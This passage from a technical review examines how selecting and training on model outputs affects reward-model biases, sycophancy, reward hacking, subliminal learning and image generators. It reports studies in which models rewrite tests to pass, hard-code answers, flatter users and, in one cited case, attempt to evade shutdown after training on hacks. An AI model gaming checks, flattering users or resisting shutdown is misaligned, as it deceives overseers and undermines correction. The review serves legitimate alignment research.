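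A confident tone has a larger effect on scores. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. When both answers were wrong, all five reward models favoured the direct one over the hedged one. Selecting outputs with these reward models would therefore make hedging rarer even where it is appropriate, and the trained model would sound more certain without becoming more accurate.

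Correcting one of these biases can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small Llama model using GRPO, with and without a penalty for each token. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions, though its multiple-choice score stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change, so the reward model alone did not cause these effects.

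Under the covariance rule, this may happen because subtracting length from the score changes the score's covariance with every trait correlated with length. Hedges take up words, so a length penalty favours answers without them. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, because the shift appears only in the newly trained model's outputs. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported the evidence needed to rule out such a shift.

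### Model style and formatting

Reward models can also give higher scores to text in the style of particular language models, a bias related to the self-preference found in models that judge their own text. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers from a collection written by 24 models and measured how typical each answer was of each of ten language models. The correlation between typicality and reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for some language models. Selecting outputs by reward could therefore pull a model towards a style that has little to do with quality.

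The order of answer options can also matter. When Fein and colleagues moved the correct option among positions A to D in multiple-choice questions, the results varied by 2 to 28 percent, depending on the reward model. If a developer built training data from such questions, some correct answers would be more likely to be kept than others only because of their letter.

### Dialect and political slant

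Reward models also work less well in some varieties of English. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety with its own grammar and pronunciation. They translated 1,843 sets of prompts and answers from mainstream English, using rules checked by AAL speakers. After translation, all 17 models agreed less often with the original preferences, by an average of four points. One model correctly favoured a refusal when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but favoured an answer that supplied a PIN when the same request was in AAL. Selecting outputs with these models would therefore let through more bad answers to people who write in AAL.

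All 17 models also gave higher scores to the mainstream English version of an answer, even when the prompt was in AAL. Translation errors may explain part of this. On human-written pairs, which had no prompts and came mostly from social media, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored AAL higher and two showed no clear difference. Mire and colleagues did not train a model on the selected answers, but if the translated results hold for natural text, selection would make AAL rarer in a model that sometimes used it. Whether that would be a loss depends on the users. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less desirable than one that used standard English.

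The evidence on political slant is harder to interpret. According to *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), chat models often lean further left than the base models they come from. Annotators' preferences during post-training could be the cause. But base models often fail to follow instructions or produce incoherent text, which makes their slant hard to measure and could make the difference look larger than it is.

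In a controlled experiment, a model's output drifted to the political right without any selection of answers. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on news articles and then, for three rounds, on its own unfiltered continuations of articles. In each round they used fewer left-leaning articles as prompts, to imitate a group of users gradually leaving a service. On a balanced test set, the share of right-leaning continuations rose from 55.9 to 71.4 percent. When they trained on human-written text instead, with the same changing mix of articles, the share rose only to 59.8 percent.

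The changing mix therefore seems to account for about 4 of the 15.5 points. The covariance rule predicts no change without selection, so the rest must come from other parts of the process, such as how the researchers sampled the model or the model's imperfect fit to the samples. Restarting from the base model in each round reduced the final share to 64.9 percent. A growing political slant in a model trained on its own outputs therefore does not by itself show that the selector favours one side.

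### When selection weakens a bias

When the covariance is negative, the same procedure weakens a trait. Hahm and colleagues saw this on a small scale in the two ordinary models whose good answers had no special link to "AI". With an outside reward model, increasing $N$ from 4 to 16 lowered the keyword's share from 15.6 to 13.4 percent in one and from 17.6 to 14.8 percent in the other.

Selection can increase sycophancy on some prompts and reduce it on others. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and, for each, generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. When they applied best-of-N to another model's responses, sycophancy rose with $N$ on those prompts and fell on the others. Averaging over all prompts would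 have hidden part of both effects. A developer can compare rewards this way before training to find the prompts where selection is likely to do harm.

Selection can also counteract a slant that the selector does not measure directly. To reduce the political drift in their news experiment, Wang and colleagues sampled four continuations per article from a smaller Qwen model. They favoured fluent continuations that stayed close in content to the article's real ending, and adjusted the sampling to keep more from left-leaning articles. This reduced the slant more than the other four strategies they tried, including keeping the highest-scoring continuation for each prompt. A continuation that departs from its article's politics probably tends to depart from its content too, so checking content removes some of the slant. But the method needs the real endings for comparison, and a developer must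 know which group's share is shrinking to sample more from that group.

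## Misaligned behaviour that survives or grows under selection

Selection can act on misaligned behaviour in the same way as it acts on a fairly harmless trait, such as a fondness for goblins. Researchers study this with model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known fault. Africa and Mani built 108 of them from seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers implanted four kinds of fault. The sycophantic models were trained on about 20 examples in which a user correctly states the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. Afterwards, these models also confirmed wrong answers. The reward-hacking models were trained on about 1,000 examples of harmless cheating from *School of Reward Hacks*, such as code that handles only the test cases. A third group was trained on risky financial advice and developed emergent misalignment, which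 is broad misbehaviour after narrow training. The last group learned a spurious correlation, rating restaurant reviews as positive if they mentioned the ambience.

Africa and Mani then applied their seven self-agreement methods. The first five fine-tune the model on its own answers to new prompts. One keeps the likeliest of three samples. The second has a small outside model choose among three answers produced by different decoding methods. The third keeps an answer only if the model gives the same one in another format, such as after step-by-step reasoning. The fourth has the model revise a draft, and the fifth has it grade its answer and put the grade in front. Neither of these two discards anything. The sixth and seventh methods train the model to treat a leading version of a prompt as it treats a neutral one.

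| Fault | Runs in which it shrank, all seven methods | Runs in which it shrank, five own-answer methods | Average change, five own-answer methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | 64% | −1.8 points |
| Reward hacking | 63% | 53% | −9.1 points |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | 50% | −0.3 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | 25% | +4.2 points |

The average changes leave out the 70-billion-parameter models. The paper's text gives a total of 602 runs, but the totals behind the first column add up to 682, apparently because the text lists 80 runs for the last two methods combined when each had 80.

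Those two methods account for much of the improvement in reward hacking, which fell in 39 of their 40 runs. But their models averaged 26 to 28 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 percent, compared with about 52 percent for the other methods. Reward hacking may have stopped in some of these models because they could no longer do the tasks. With the other five methods, it fell in just over half of the runs, although the average drop was large.

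The result for sycophancy is much clearer, with two cautions. A run counts as an improvement only if the fault became less common, so runs with no change count against the method. The significance tests also treat all runs as independent, although many started from the same organism.

### When higher scores go with the fault

Let $\eta(s)$ be the share of answers with score $s$ that are misaligned. Africa and Mani proved that if $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, the highest-scoring of $k$ answers is misaligned at least as often as a single random answer, and increasing $k$ never lowers that rate. If $\eta$ never rises with the score, selection never makes misalignment more common.

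The winner's score, $S_{\max}$, tends to be higher than the score $S$ of a single sample, so when $\eta$ rises with the score, the winner's probability of being misaligned, $\mathbb{E}[\eta(S_{\max})]$, is at least $\mathbb{E}[\eta(S)]$. Suppose the misaligned share climbs steadily from 10 percent among the lowest-scoring answers to 30 percent among the highest. A single sample is then misaligned 20 percent of the time, the best of three 25 percent, and the best of 16 about 29 percent. The covariance rule gives the same direction, but a rising $\eta$ also rules out reversals between small and large $N$.

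A developer can estimate this slope before training by scoring a batch of samples and checking them for the fault. Africa and Mani did this and found that the slope was mostly close to flat. They divided answers into ten groups by score, and in most cases the misaligned share varied by less than 10 percentage points across the groups. For reward hacking in the 70-billion-parameter Llama Instruct model, it ranged from 47 to 56 percent. If the share rose or fell steadily by 9 points from the lowest-scoring group to the highest, choosing the best of three answers would change it by only about 2 points. Yet training on answers chosen by the outside ranking model reduced reward hacking by 27.7 points on average.

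The clearest exception was reward hacking in the 8-billion-parameter Llama Instruct model, where the highest-scoring answers showed it less often than the lowest-scoring ones. The paper interprets this as a sign that selection would increase reward hacking, but its own proposition implies the opposite, and reward hacking did fall in that model.

### Training without selection

Africa and Mani tested whether selection caused the drop in reward hacking by varying the number of candidates on Llama-3.1-8B. If it had, more candidates should have changed the result in a consistent direction, but they didn't. With a single candidate, and therefore no selection, hacking fell by 14.6 to 22.0 points under three methods. With 16 candidates, it fell by 7.3 to 9.8 points. The results in between were erratic, and with two candidates one method raised hacking by 9.8 points.

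A control trained the model on all of its own greedy answers, one per prompt. Across 20 runs per fault, reward hacking fell by 7.1 points on average and emergent misalignment by 0.8. Both fell in most runs, much as they did with the more elaborate methods.

Africa and Mani attribute these effects to "distributional shift", meaning that the training answers as a whole differ from what the model normally writes. This explains the cause only loosely, because training on all of a model's ordinary samples has no average effect at first. The shift must come from something else, such as greedy decoding, a low sampling temperature or an imperfect fit to a few hundred examples. Greedy decoding favours a model's most common behaviour, but that alone can't explain why the two faults diverged, because they were about equally common before this training, at 78 percent in the sycophantic models and 76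 percent in the reward-hacking models. A fault implanted by brief fine-tuning may also wear off with more fine-tuning.

Sycophancy is the exception. It fell by 0.7 points with the greedy control but rose by 4.2 to 7.8 points with four of the five own-answer methods. Several of these methods sample at a higher temperature than the control, so the comparison is not entirely fair. The method that checks for agreement between formats avoids this problem because it also trains on greedy answers. It differs from the control mainly in discarding answers that change with the format. In matched runs, it raised sycophancy by 7.2 points more than the control did. Only this one of the five comparisons reached statistical significance, and it did so narrowly.

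The result fits Africa and Mani's prediction that self-agreement entrenches stable faults. They found that sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while reward hacks took many forms. They also found that the training answers of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama Instruct models diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect, because a fault can vary between two models and still be stable within each.

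### Outside reward models and earlier training

The experiment closest to ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning used an independently trained reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to pick the best of several answers. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, though one round raised it by an average of just 1.5 points. Reward hacking fell in 13 of the runs and emergent misalignment in 15. The tendency for sycophancy to rise while the other two fall therefore does not depend on a model judging itself.

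Earlier alignment training seems to protect against the growth in sycophancy. Across the five own-answer methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 0.2 in the Instruct version, while reward hacking fell by about 15 points in both. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to RLHF, but the two versions differ in all of their post-training, so another stage could be responsible. With the five models weighted equally, the base model also accounts for about 4 of the 4.2 points in the overall average, so sycophancy barely changed on average in the other four.

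The effect of the prompt-comparison methods also depends on what the model already does. Earlier researchers used these methods to reduce sycophancy in normally aligned models, whose answers to neutral prompts were mostly honest. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so training them to be consistent often meant training them to be consistently sycophantic.

The results for smaller models may not carry over to larger ones. In the two 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking grew in all ten runs, by 23.0 points on average, while emergent misalignment shrank in all ten. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may reward hack more coherently, which would make the behaviour more stable. Each setting was run with only one random seed, so this evidence is at most suggestive.

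Training also had unintended effects on behaviour. On StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. The main text describes this as a loss of safety, though one passage in the appendix describes higher scores as safer.

All of these faults were artificial, and language models judged many of the answers. Africa and Mani did not test scheming, in which a model deliberately hides its aims, but they expect it to behave like a coherent fault. If so, training for self-agreement could entrench it.

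### Honest answers written under a bad prompt

Training data can pass on a bad tendency even after a selector has rejected every bad answer. In 2025, a group of researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems in which one test case was wrong, so only a program with a special exception could pass all the tests. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to add such exceptions, and it did so 28 percent of the time. They then drew ten samples per problem, kept only honest solutions, and checked these with a language model and by hand, which left 146 answers.

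The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these answers without the instruction that encouraged hacking. The model then hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. Hacking fell when they left the instruction in place during training.

The mechanism is the same as in context distillation. If $c$ is the instruction, the accepted samples follow

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x, c)\,a(x,y)}{Z(x,c)}$$

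and training without $c$ moves $p(y \mid x)$ towards this distribution. The filter removes the hacks but leaves the instruction's other effects. Half of the accepted answers mentioned the test cases in their reasoning, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent noted that one was wrong. In one answer, the model considered adding conditions to work around the wrong results, then wrote a correct function. Training on such answers makes the model think about hacking more often, and on a new problem it may go through with it.

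Among other models trained on the same 146 answers, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. A model that already reasons about hacking has little to learn from the reasoning in these answers, but it can still learn from their honest endings. In every model, however, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in, so the visible reasoning probably causes at least part of the effect.

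Critics objected that the data were clean only in a narrow sense, since many of the answers openly discussed hacking. The researchers did not train on the code alone, which would show how much the reasoning matters. They reported that training on the honest answers, with the instruction removed, caused nearly as much hacking as ordinary training only on hacks. One critic considered this comparison misleading, because the ordinary training kept the instruction and could have taught the model to hack only when told to.

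The experiment covers one kind of problem and a small dataset, and the researchers say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models hack today. The result applies most directly to developers who sample with a special prompt and remove it before training, as in context distillation. They would need to check how the prompt changed the reasoning as well as the answers.

### Subliminal learning

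The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the answers, so the answers may also carry a signal that no reader could see. Cloud and colleagues described such a signal in 2025 and called its transmission subliminal learning. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep only the answers made up of numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on them. The student sometimes names cats when asked for its favourite animal, although its fine-tuning data never mentions them.

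The effect seemed to require that the teacher and the student start from the same base model. According to Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models, and their theory suggests why. Let $d$ be the small difference in parameters between the teacher and the base model. To a first approximation, this difference changes the model's outputs on number prompts by $Jd$, where the matrix $J$ depends on the base model. If the student starts from the same base and learns to match those outputs by minimising the squared error, its first step is $\gamma J^\top J d$, where $\gamma$ is the step size. The inner product of this step with the teacher's own change is

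$$\gamma\, d^\top J^\top J d = \gamma \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore cannot initially move against the teacher's change, and moves partly along it whenever that change affects the numbers. This can also alter the student's behaviour on other subjects. The argument does not apply to a student from another base, because its $J$ and parameters are different.

Later experiments mostly support the condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between OLMo and Qwen models in both directions and concluded that none transferred. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether an ability would transfer. A Qwen model trained to count letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions, and training on those answers made a student from the same base better at counting letters. A student from a different base, Nemotron,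 scored 9.5 percent after the same training, compared with 9.3 percent for its control, though direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9 percent.

Tang and colleagues found that transfer was usually much weaker between different models. They worked with small models, mostly with 160 million parameters, and counted how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students passed this test, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting parameters and saw their pretraining data in a different order, 19 percent passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, 14 percent passed, with a median gain of 2.5 points. Transfer therefore does not require a shared base.

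Part of the signal may lie in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. The Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the original effect, and the OLMo students 5 to 36 percent. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a different explanation, that the signal depends on a few "divergence tokens", the points where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Masking these tokens during training removes most of the transfer.

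Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile effect. They fine-tuned students with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The effect was strongest at intermediate matrix sizes and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's message. In one test, a student named wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4 percent with the system prompt from its training and 12.9 percent without a system prompt. But Tang and colleagues got transfer in a Pythia model while training all its parameters, so the effect is not only a product of LoRA.

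A model trained on its own outputs automatically shares a base with the model that generated them. If the two are identical, there is no difference to transmit. A difference arises when the developer samples under a special prompt or restarts each round from the original checkpoint, as in ReST-EM. Restarting discards the parameter changes from earlier rounds, but subliminal learning could restore some of their effects through accepted samples that look harmless. None of these experiments tested a restart, so the size of this risk is unknown.

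### Hacks that pass the filter

Reward hacks can also enter the training data because the selector accepts them. When the selector is a test that the model can cheat, it accepts every successful hack. But in Africa and Mani's smaller models, cheating outputs scored hardly any better than others, and reward hacking tended to decline.

An early study, *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, ran 15 rounds of expert iteration on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using four datasets in which bad behaviour, such as sycophancy, earned a higher score. In each round, the model gave five answers to each of 100 prompts per dataset and was then fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.

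The researchers then tested the model on four other datasets it had not trained on, and it hacked 2.6 times as often as before training. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point, in a task where an email assistant could hide a complaint about itself, to 19 points, in one where the model chose between sound code and code written only to pass the tests. All the training answers came from the model itself. In its written reasoning, the model also gave more attention to what the user believed and how a grader would score the answer. Such reasoning helps with hacking in many settings, which may explain why the behaviour spread. However, the tasks were simple multiple-choice questions that the researchers had designed to reward hacking.

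*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied a more realistic case, in which a few hacks get past an ordinary filter. The model must combine several numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. It can pass by solving the problem, changing the target, or rewriting the test to accept any answer. Because the arithmetic is easy to check, the researchers always know which of these happened.

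OpenAI's o4-mini produced about 16,000 solutions, of which 15,599 passed the test and were kept. About 1.2 percent of these, fewer than 200, were hacks. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. Like lucky guesses, hacks are therefore likely to be most common among the accepted answers to hard problems.

Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned other models on the filtered data and then trained them with GRPO, using the same test as the reward. The models almost never hacked at the start of this second stage, so a check then could have missed the problem. Within a few hundred steps, the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80 to 90 percent. Neither model learned to hack without the fine-tuning, so the reinforcement learning had amplified a tendency the models had picked up from it.

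Llama-3.1-8B almost never hacked even after the same fine-tuning, and two smaller models' hacking rates stayed below 20 percent. Two of the eight models also learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. To isolate the effect of the hacks in the data, Khalifa and colleagues built sets of 2,000 examples in which hacks made up 5, 10 or 20 percent. Across three small models, hacking generally began earlier when the share of hacks was higher. In two of them, it also levelled off at a lower rate with 5 percent than with 10 or 20.

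The tendency spread to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, Khalifa and colleagues showed the models up to three test cases per problem and used another language model to spot programs that hard-coded the expected results. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks rose from 3 to 38 percent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 3 percent after fine-tuning to 17 percent after reinforcement learning in Qwen3-8B. The models had learned to rewrite the test but hard-coded answers on HumanEval, so they seem to have acquired a general tendency to exploit tests. *School of Reward Hacks* found that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on harmless hacks alone also led it to fantasise about establishing a dictatorship and try to evade shutdown.

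The hacks in *Countdown-Code* came from a stronger teacher, so the experiment does not show how often a model's own samples would introduce them. But a filter that checks only whether the test passes would accept hacks from either source. When Khalifa and colleagues removed every hack before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78 percent of the problems honestly, the best result of any remedy they tried. Penalising hacks during reinforcement learning also worked and required only a program that detected changes to the files. Removing hacks beforehand requires a reliable check of every training example, which is easy for arithmetic but much harder for most software.

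## The same method in image generators

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. Developers can sample images from them, select some and fine-tune on those, much as they do with language models, and the accepted images follow the same filtered distribution $q$. But the fine-tuning step has to change, because the exact probability of an output is hard to compute for a diffusion model, unlike for a language model. A diffusion model could reach the same picture through countless sequences of noisy images, and the exact probability combines all of them.

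### The denoising loss in place of likelihood

To train a diffusion model, a developer takes an image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ increases, so later steps contain more noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image and the prompt $c$ and predicts the noise. The training loss is its squared error,

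$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big[w_t\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon \rVert^2\big]$$

where $w_t$ sets the weight of each noise level. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.8, the noise is 0.5 and $\alpha_t$ is 0.36. The noisy pixel is then $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.88$. If the network predicts noise of 0.3, its squared error is 0.04, and its prediction implies an original pixel of 1.07.

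*Bridging SFT and DPO for Diffusion Model Alignment with Self-Sampling Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) explains that minimising the denoising loss maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the training images, so a low error on an image serves as a proxy for a high probability. The proxy is only approximate, because the bound requires particular weights $w_t$ and developers usually use a constant instead.

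In one round, a developer might give the prompt "a red bicycle under a tree", generate eight images from different starting noise, score them, and fine-tune on the best one with the denoising loss. Each accepted image supplies many training examples because the developer can add different amounts of noise to it. The scores usually come from a learned model. LAION-Aesthetic rates how attractive an image is, while PickScore and HPSv2 predict which image people would choose. Zhang and colleagues consider a fourth model, ImageReward, the most sensitive of these to whether the image matches the prompt. Developers can also use reward-weighted regression, multiplying each image's denoising loss by that image's weight.

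Developers can also train image generators more directly. Because pixels vary continuously, unlike tokens, a developer can calculate how to change an image to raise its score and use the result to adjust the generator. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference* that this approach and reinforcement learning often overoptimise the reward, which lowers image quality and variety.

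Some newer generators produce an image in one or a few steps. They lack the usable likelihood or long denoising path that many alignment methods need. Lee and colleagues propose a method that needs only samples. It moves each generated image towards higher reward and towards reference images, pushes generated images apart to preserve variety, and trains the generator to produce the adjusted images.

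### Self-Sampling Preference Optimization

DPO needs the probabilities of both outputs in a pair. Its image version, Diffusion-DPO, uses differences in denoising error instead, but still requires pairs that people have labelled. Zhang and colleagues designed Self-Sampling Preference Optimization (SSPO) to use only the preferred images from such pairs and compare them with images the model generates. The preferred images come from outside the model, in Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human choices between pictures made by other generators.

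SSPO saves checkpoints of the model during training. For each prompt, it generates an image with a randomly chosen checkpoint. It then adds noise to the human-preferred image and checks whether the current model or the checkpoint predicts that noise better. If the current model does, SSPO treats the checkpoint's image as the loser and makes a DPO update. Otherwise, it assumes the checkpoint's image may be good and trains the model towards both images, as SFT would.

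In symbols, let $d_w$ be the current model's denoising error on the preferred image minus the checkpoint's error, and let $d_r$ be the same difference on the checkpoint's own image. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(-\beta T w_t\,(d_w - s\,d_r)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $T$ is the number of noise levels and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to the differences. The switch $s$ is 1 when $d_w$ is negative and −1 otherwise. If the current model's error on the preferred image is 0.10 and the checkpoint's is 0.12, $s$ is 1, and training raises the error on the checkpoint's image. If the checkpoint's error is 0.09, $s$ is −1, and training lowers the error on both images. The rule never examines the quality of the checkpoint's image directly, so it can misjudge individual cases.

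Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model with about 860 million parameters, and scored the images it generated from Pick-a-Pic's validation prompts. SPIN-Diffusion is an earlier method that always treats the model's own images as losers.

| Method | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.53 | 23.79 | −0.163 | 5.365 |
| SFT on preferred images | 21.32 | 27.14 | 0.519 | 5.642 |
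| Diffusion-DPO | 20.98 | 25.05 | 0.112 | 5.505 |
| SPIN-Diffusion | 21.55 | 27.10 | 0.484 | 5.929 |
| SSPO | 21.57 | 27.20 | 0.615 | 5.772 |

SSPO had the highest score on three of the four measures, but plain SFT achieved 76 percent of SSPO's gain on PickScore, 88 percent on ImageReward and 98 percent on HPSv2. SFT also beat Diffusion-DPO on every measure. With the larger SDXL model, SSPO raised PickScore from 21.95 to 23.24, compared with 22.64 for Diffusion-DPO. In a test on time-lapse video, SFT lowered FID (lower is better) from 134.9 to 129.1, and SSPO lowered it to 115.3.

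When Zhang and colleagues removed the switch and always treated the checkpoint's image as the loser, ImageReward fell to 0.366, well below SFT. When they kept the switch but ignored the checkpoint's image in the SFT case, ImageReward was 0.606, almost the same as with the full method. So the switch seems to help because it avoids pushing the model away from decent images, not because it teaches the model to imitate its own images.

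Choosing checkpoints at random also worked better than a fixed choice. Always using the original model gave an ImageReward of 0.562, and performance declined as training continued. Always using the latest checkpoint gave 0.537, and training was less stable.

All four scores come from learned models that rate one image at a time, so they would not reveal a loss of variety across images. PickScore also comes from the same project as the training data, so it may favour methods trained on those preferences.

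### Neon: reversing the effect of self-training

When a diffusion model trains on its own images without selection, the result depends on how the developer sampled them. Most text-to-image systems use classifier-free guidance, which predicts the noise with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+g)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - g\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)$$

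Here $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt and $g$ is the guidance strength. Stronger guidance makes images match the prompt better, but also makes them more alike. The average first update would be zero with ordinary samples, but it isn't with guided ones, because they don't follow the model's own distribution. Training on guided samples moves the model towards typical images.

Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2026), in *Neon*, turn this harm into an improvement. They start with a model whose parameters are $\theta_r$, generate images with its usual sampler, and briefly fine-tune on all of them to get a worse model, $\theta_s$. They then move the original parameters in the opposite direction:

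$$\theta = (1+w)\,\theta_r - w\,\theta_s$$

If fine-tuning raises one parameter from 0.50 to 0.52, Neon with $w = 1$ sets it to 0.48. The method needs no new real images, no reward model and no change to the sampler.

To see why this can work, suppose real images are 70 percent common and 30 percent rare, while a model produces 80 percent common ones. A sampler that squares the two probabilities and rescales them raises the common share to 94 percent. Fine-tuning on these samples moves the model from 80 percent towards 94, so a small step in the opposite direction moves it towards 70. The same reverse step would make a model worse if it already matched the real proportions.

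The general argument compares two gradients. Let $R$ be the loss on real data and $R_{\text{syn}}$ the loss on the generated images. With ordinary gradient descent, brief fine-tuning gives $\theta_s \approx \theta_r - \alpha \nabla R_{\text{syn}}$, where $\alpha$ is the total step size. Neon therefore adds $w\alpha \nabla R_{\text{syn}}$ to the original parameters, and the real loss becomes approximately

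$$R(\theta_r) + w\alpha\,\nabla R \cdot \nabla R_{\text{syn}} + \frac{(w\alpha)^2}{2}\,\nabla R_{\text{syn}}^\top H\,\nabla R_{\text{syn}}$$

where $H$ describes the curvature of the real loss. If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, the middle term is negative and a small enough $w$ lowers the loss. Alemohammad and colleagues proved that this happens for models close to the real distribution when the sampler favours outputs that the model already makes likely. For diffusion models, the proof needs an additional assumption about the sampler's numerical errors. With a sampler that favours rare images, the theory predicts the reverse, and the developer should move towards $\theta_s$ instead.

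Neon was tested on several kinds of image generator, including flow matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models. It was also tested on xAR and VAR, which build an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds text.

| Model and dataset | FID before | FID after | Additional training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM diffusion, CIFAR-10 | 1.78 | 1.38 | 1.75% |
| EDM diffusion, small face images | 2.39 | 1.12 | 0.85% |
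| Flow matching, CIFAR-10 | 3.5 | 2.32 | 3.2% |
| VAR-d16, ImageNet | 3.30 | 2.01 | 0.64% |
| xAR-L, ImageNet | 1.28 | 1.02 | 0.36% |

The xAR-L result beat the previous record of 1.06. It used 750,000 generated images, but 1,000 were enough to reach 1.05. Images from a different kind of generator also helped, though less than the model's own. An EDM model's FID improved from 1.97 to 1.59 with images from a flow-matching model, and to 1.38 with its own. Fine-tuning on artificially corrupted real photographs and then reversing the change brought no improvement, which supports the explanation that Neon corrects a bias towards common images.

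Alemohammad and colleagues also measured precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall, the share of real images that the generator can approximate. As $w$ increased in the CIFAR-10 diffusion model, precision fell steadily while recall rose and then declined. The best FID came near the peak in recall. Neon recovers variety but makes the typical image somewhat worse, so a better FID does not mean people would prefer each picture. The result also depends on tuning. For VAR-d16, choosing $w$ and the guidance strength together gave an FID of 2.01, while choosing them separately gave 3.01.

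In Apple's experiment on code generation, by contrast, language models improved by moving towards their own truncated samples. The results may differ because a program needs the right token at many positions, so removing unlikely tokens helps, whereas FID penalises an image generator that omits unusual images.

### Self-NPO: guiding away from a weakened copy

Like Neon, *Self-NPO* (2025) makes a worse copy of a model by training it on images it generated, but it uses that copy during sampling. The guidance formula takes the original model's prediction with the prompt and moves away from the weakened copy's prediction. Self-NPO therefore makes its correction at every denoising step, while Neon makes it once, in the parameters.

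The copy must stay similar to the original because if their noise predictions were independent, each with a variance of 1, guidance would produce a variance of $(1+g)^2 + g^2$, which is 61 at $g = 5$. Training on the model's own images weakens the copy without making its predictions independent of the original's. To save compute, Self-NPO stops the denoising process partway and trains on the model's estimate of the finished image.

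With Stable Diffusion 1.5, Self-NPO raised PickScore from 20.75 to 21.00 and ImageReward from 0.106 to 0.282. An earlier version, which trains the negative model on reversed human preferences, reached 21.26 and 0.203. *Self-NPO* acknowledges that the lack of preference labels may limit how much the method can improve a model. Nine volunteers each compared 100 pairs of images and favoured those made with Self-NPO, especially for fine detail. Self-NPO also raised the PickScore of a model trained with SePPO, the first version of SSPO, from 21.51 to 21.73.

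### Sampler settings and social bias

A sampler that favours typical images can also make social stereotypes more common. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) changed only the sampler settings of trained models. They asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and had another model judge whether each person was male. As they increased the number of denoising steps, the share judged male rose from 94.9 to 98.7 percent, so women went from about one lawyer in 20 to one in 77. Image quality, measured by HPSv2, levelled off early while the skew kept growing.

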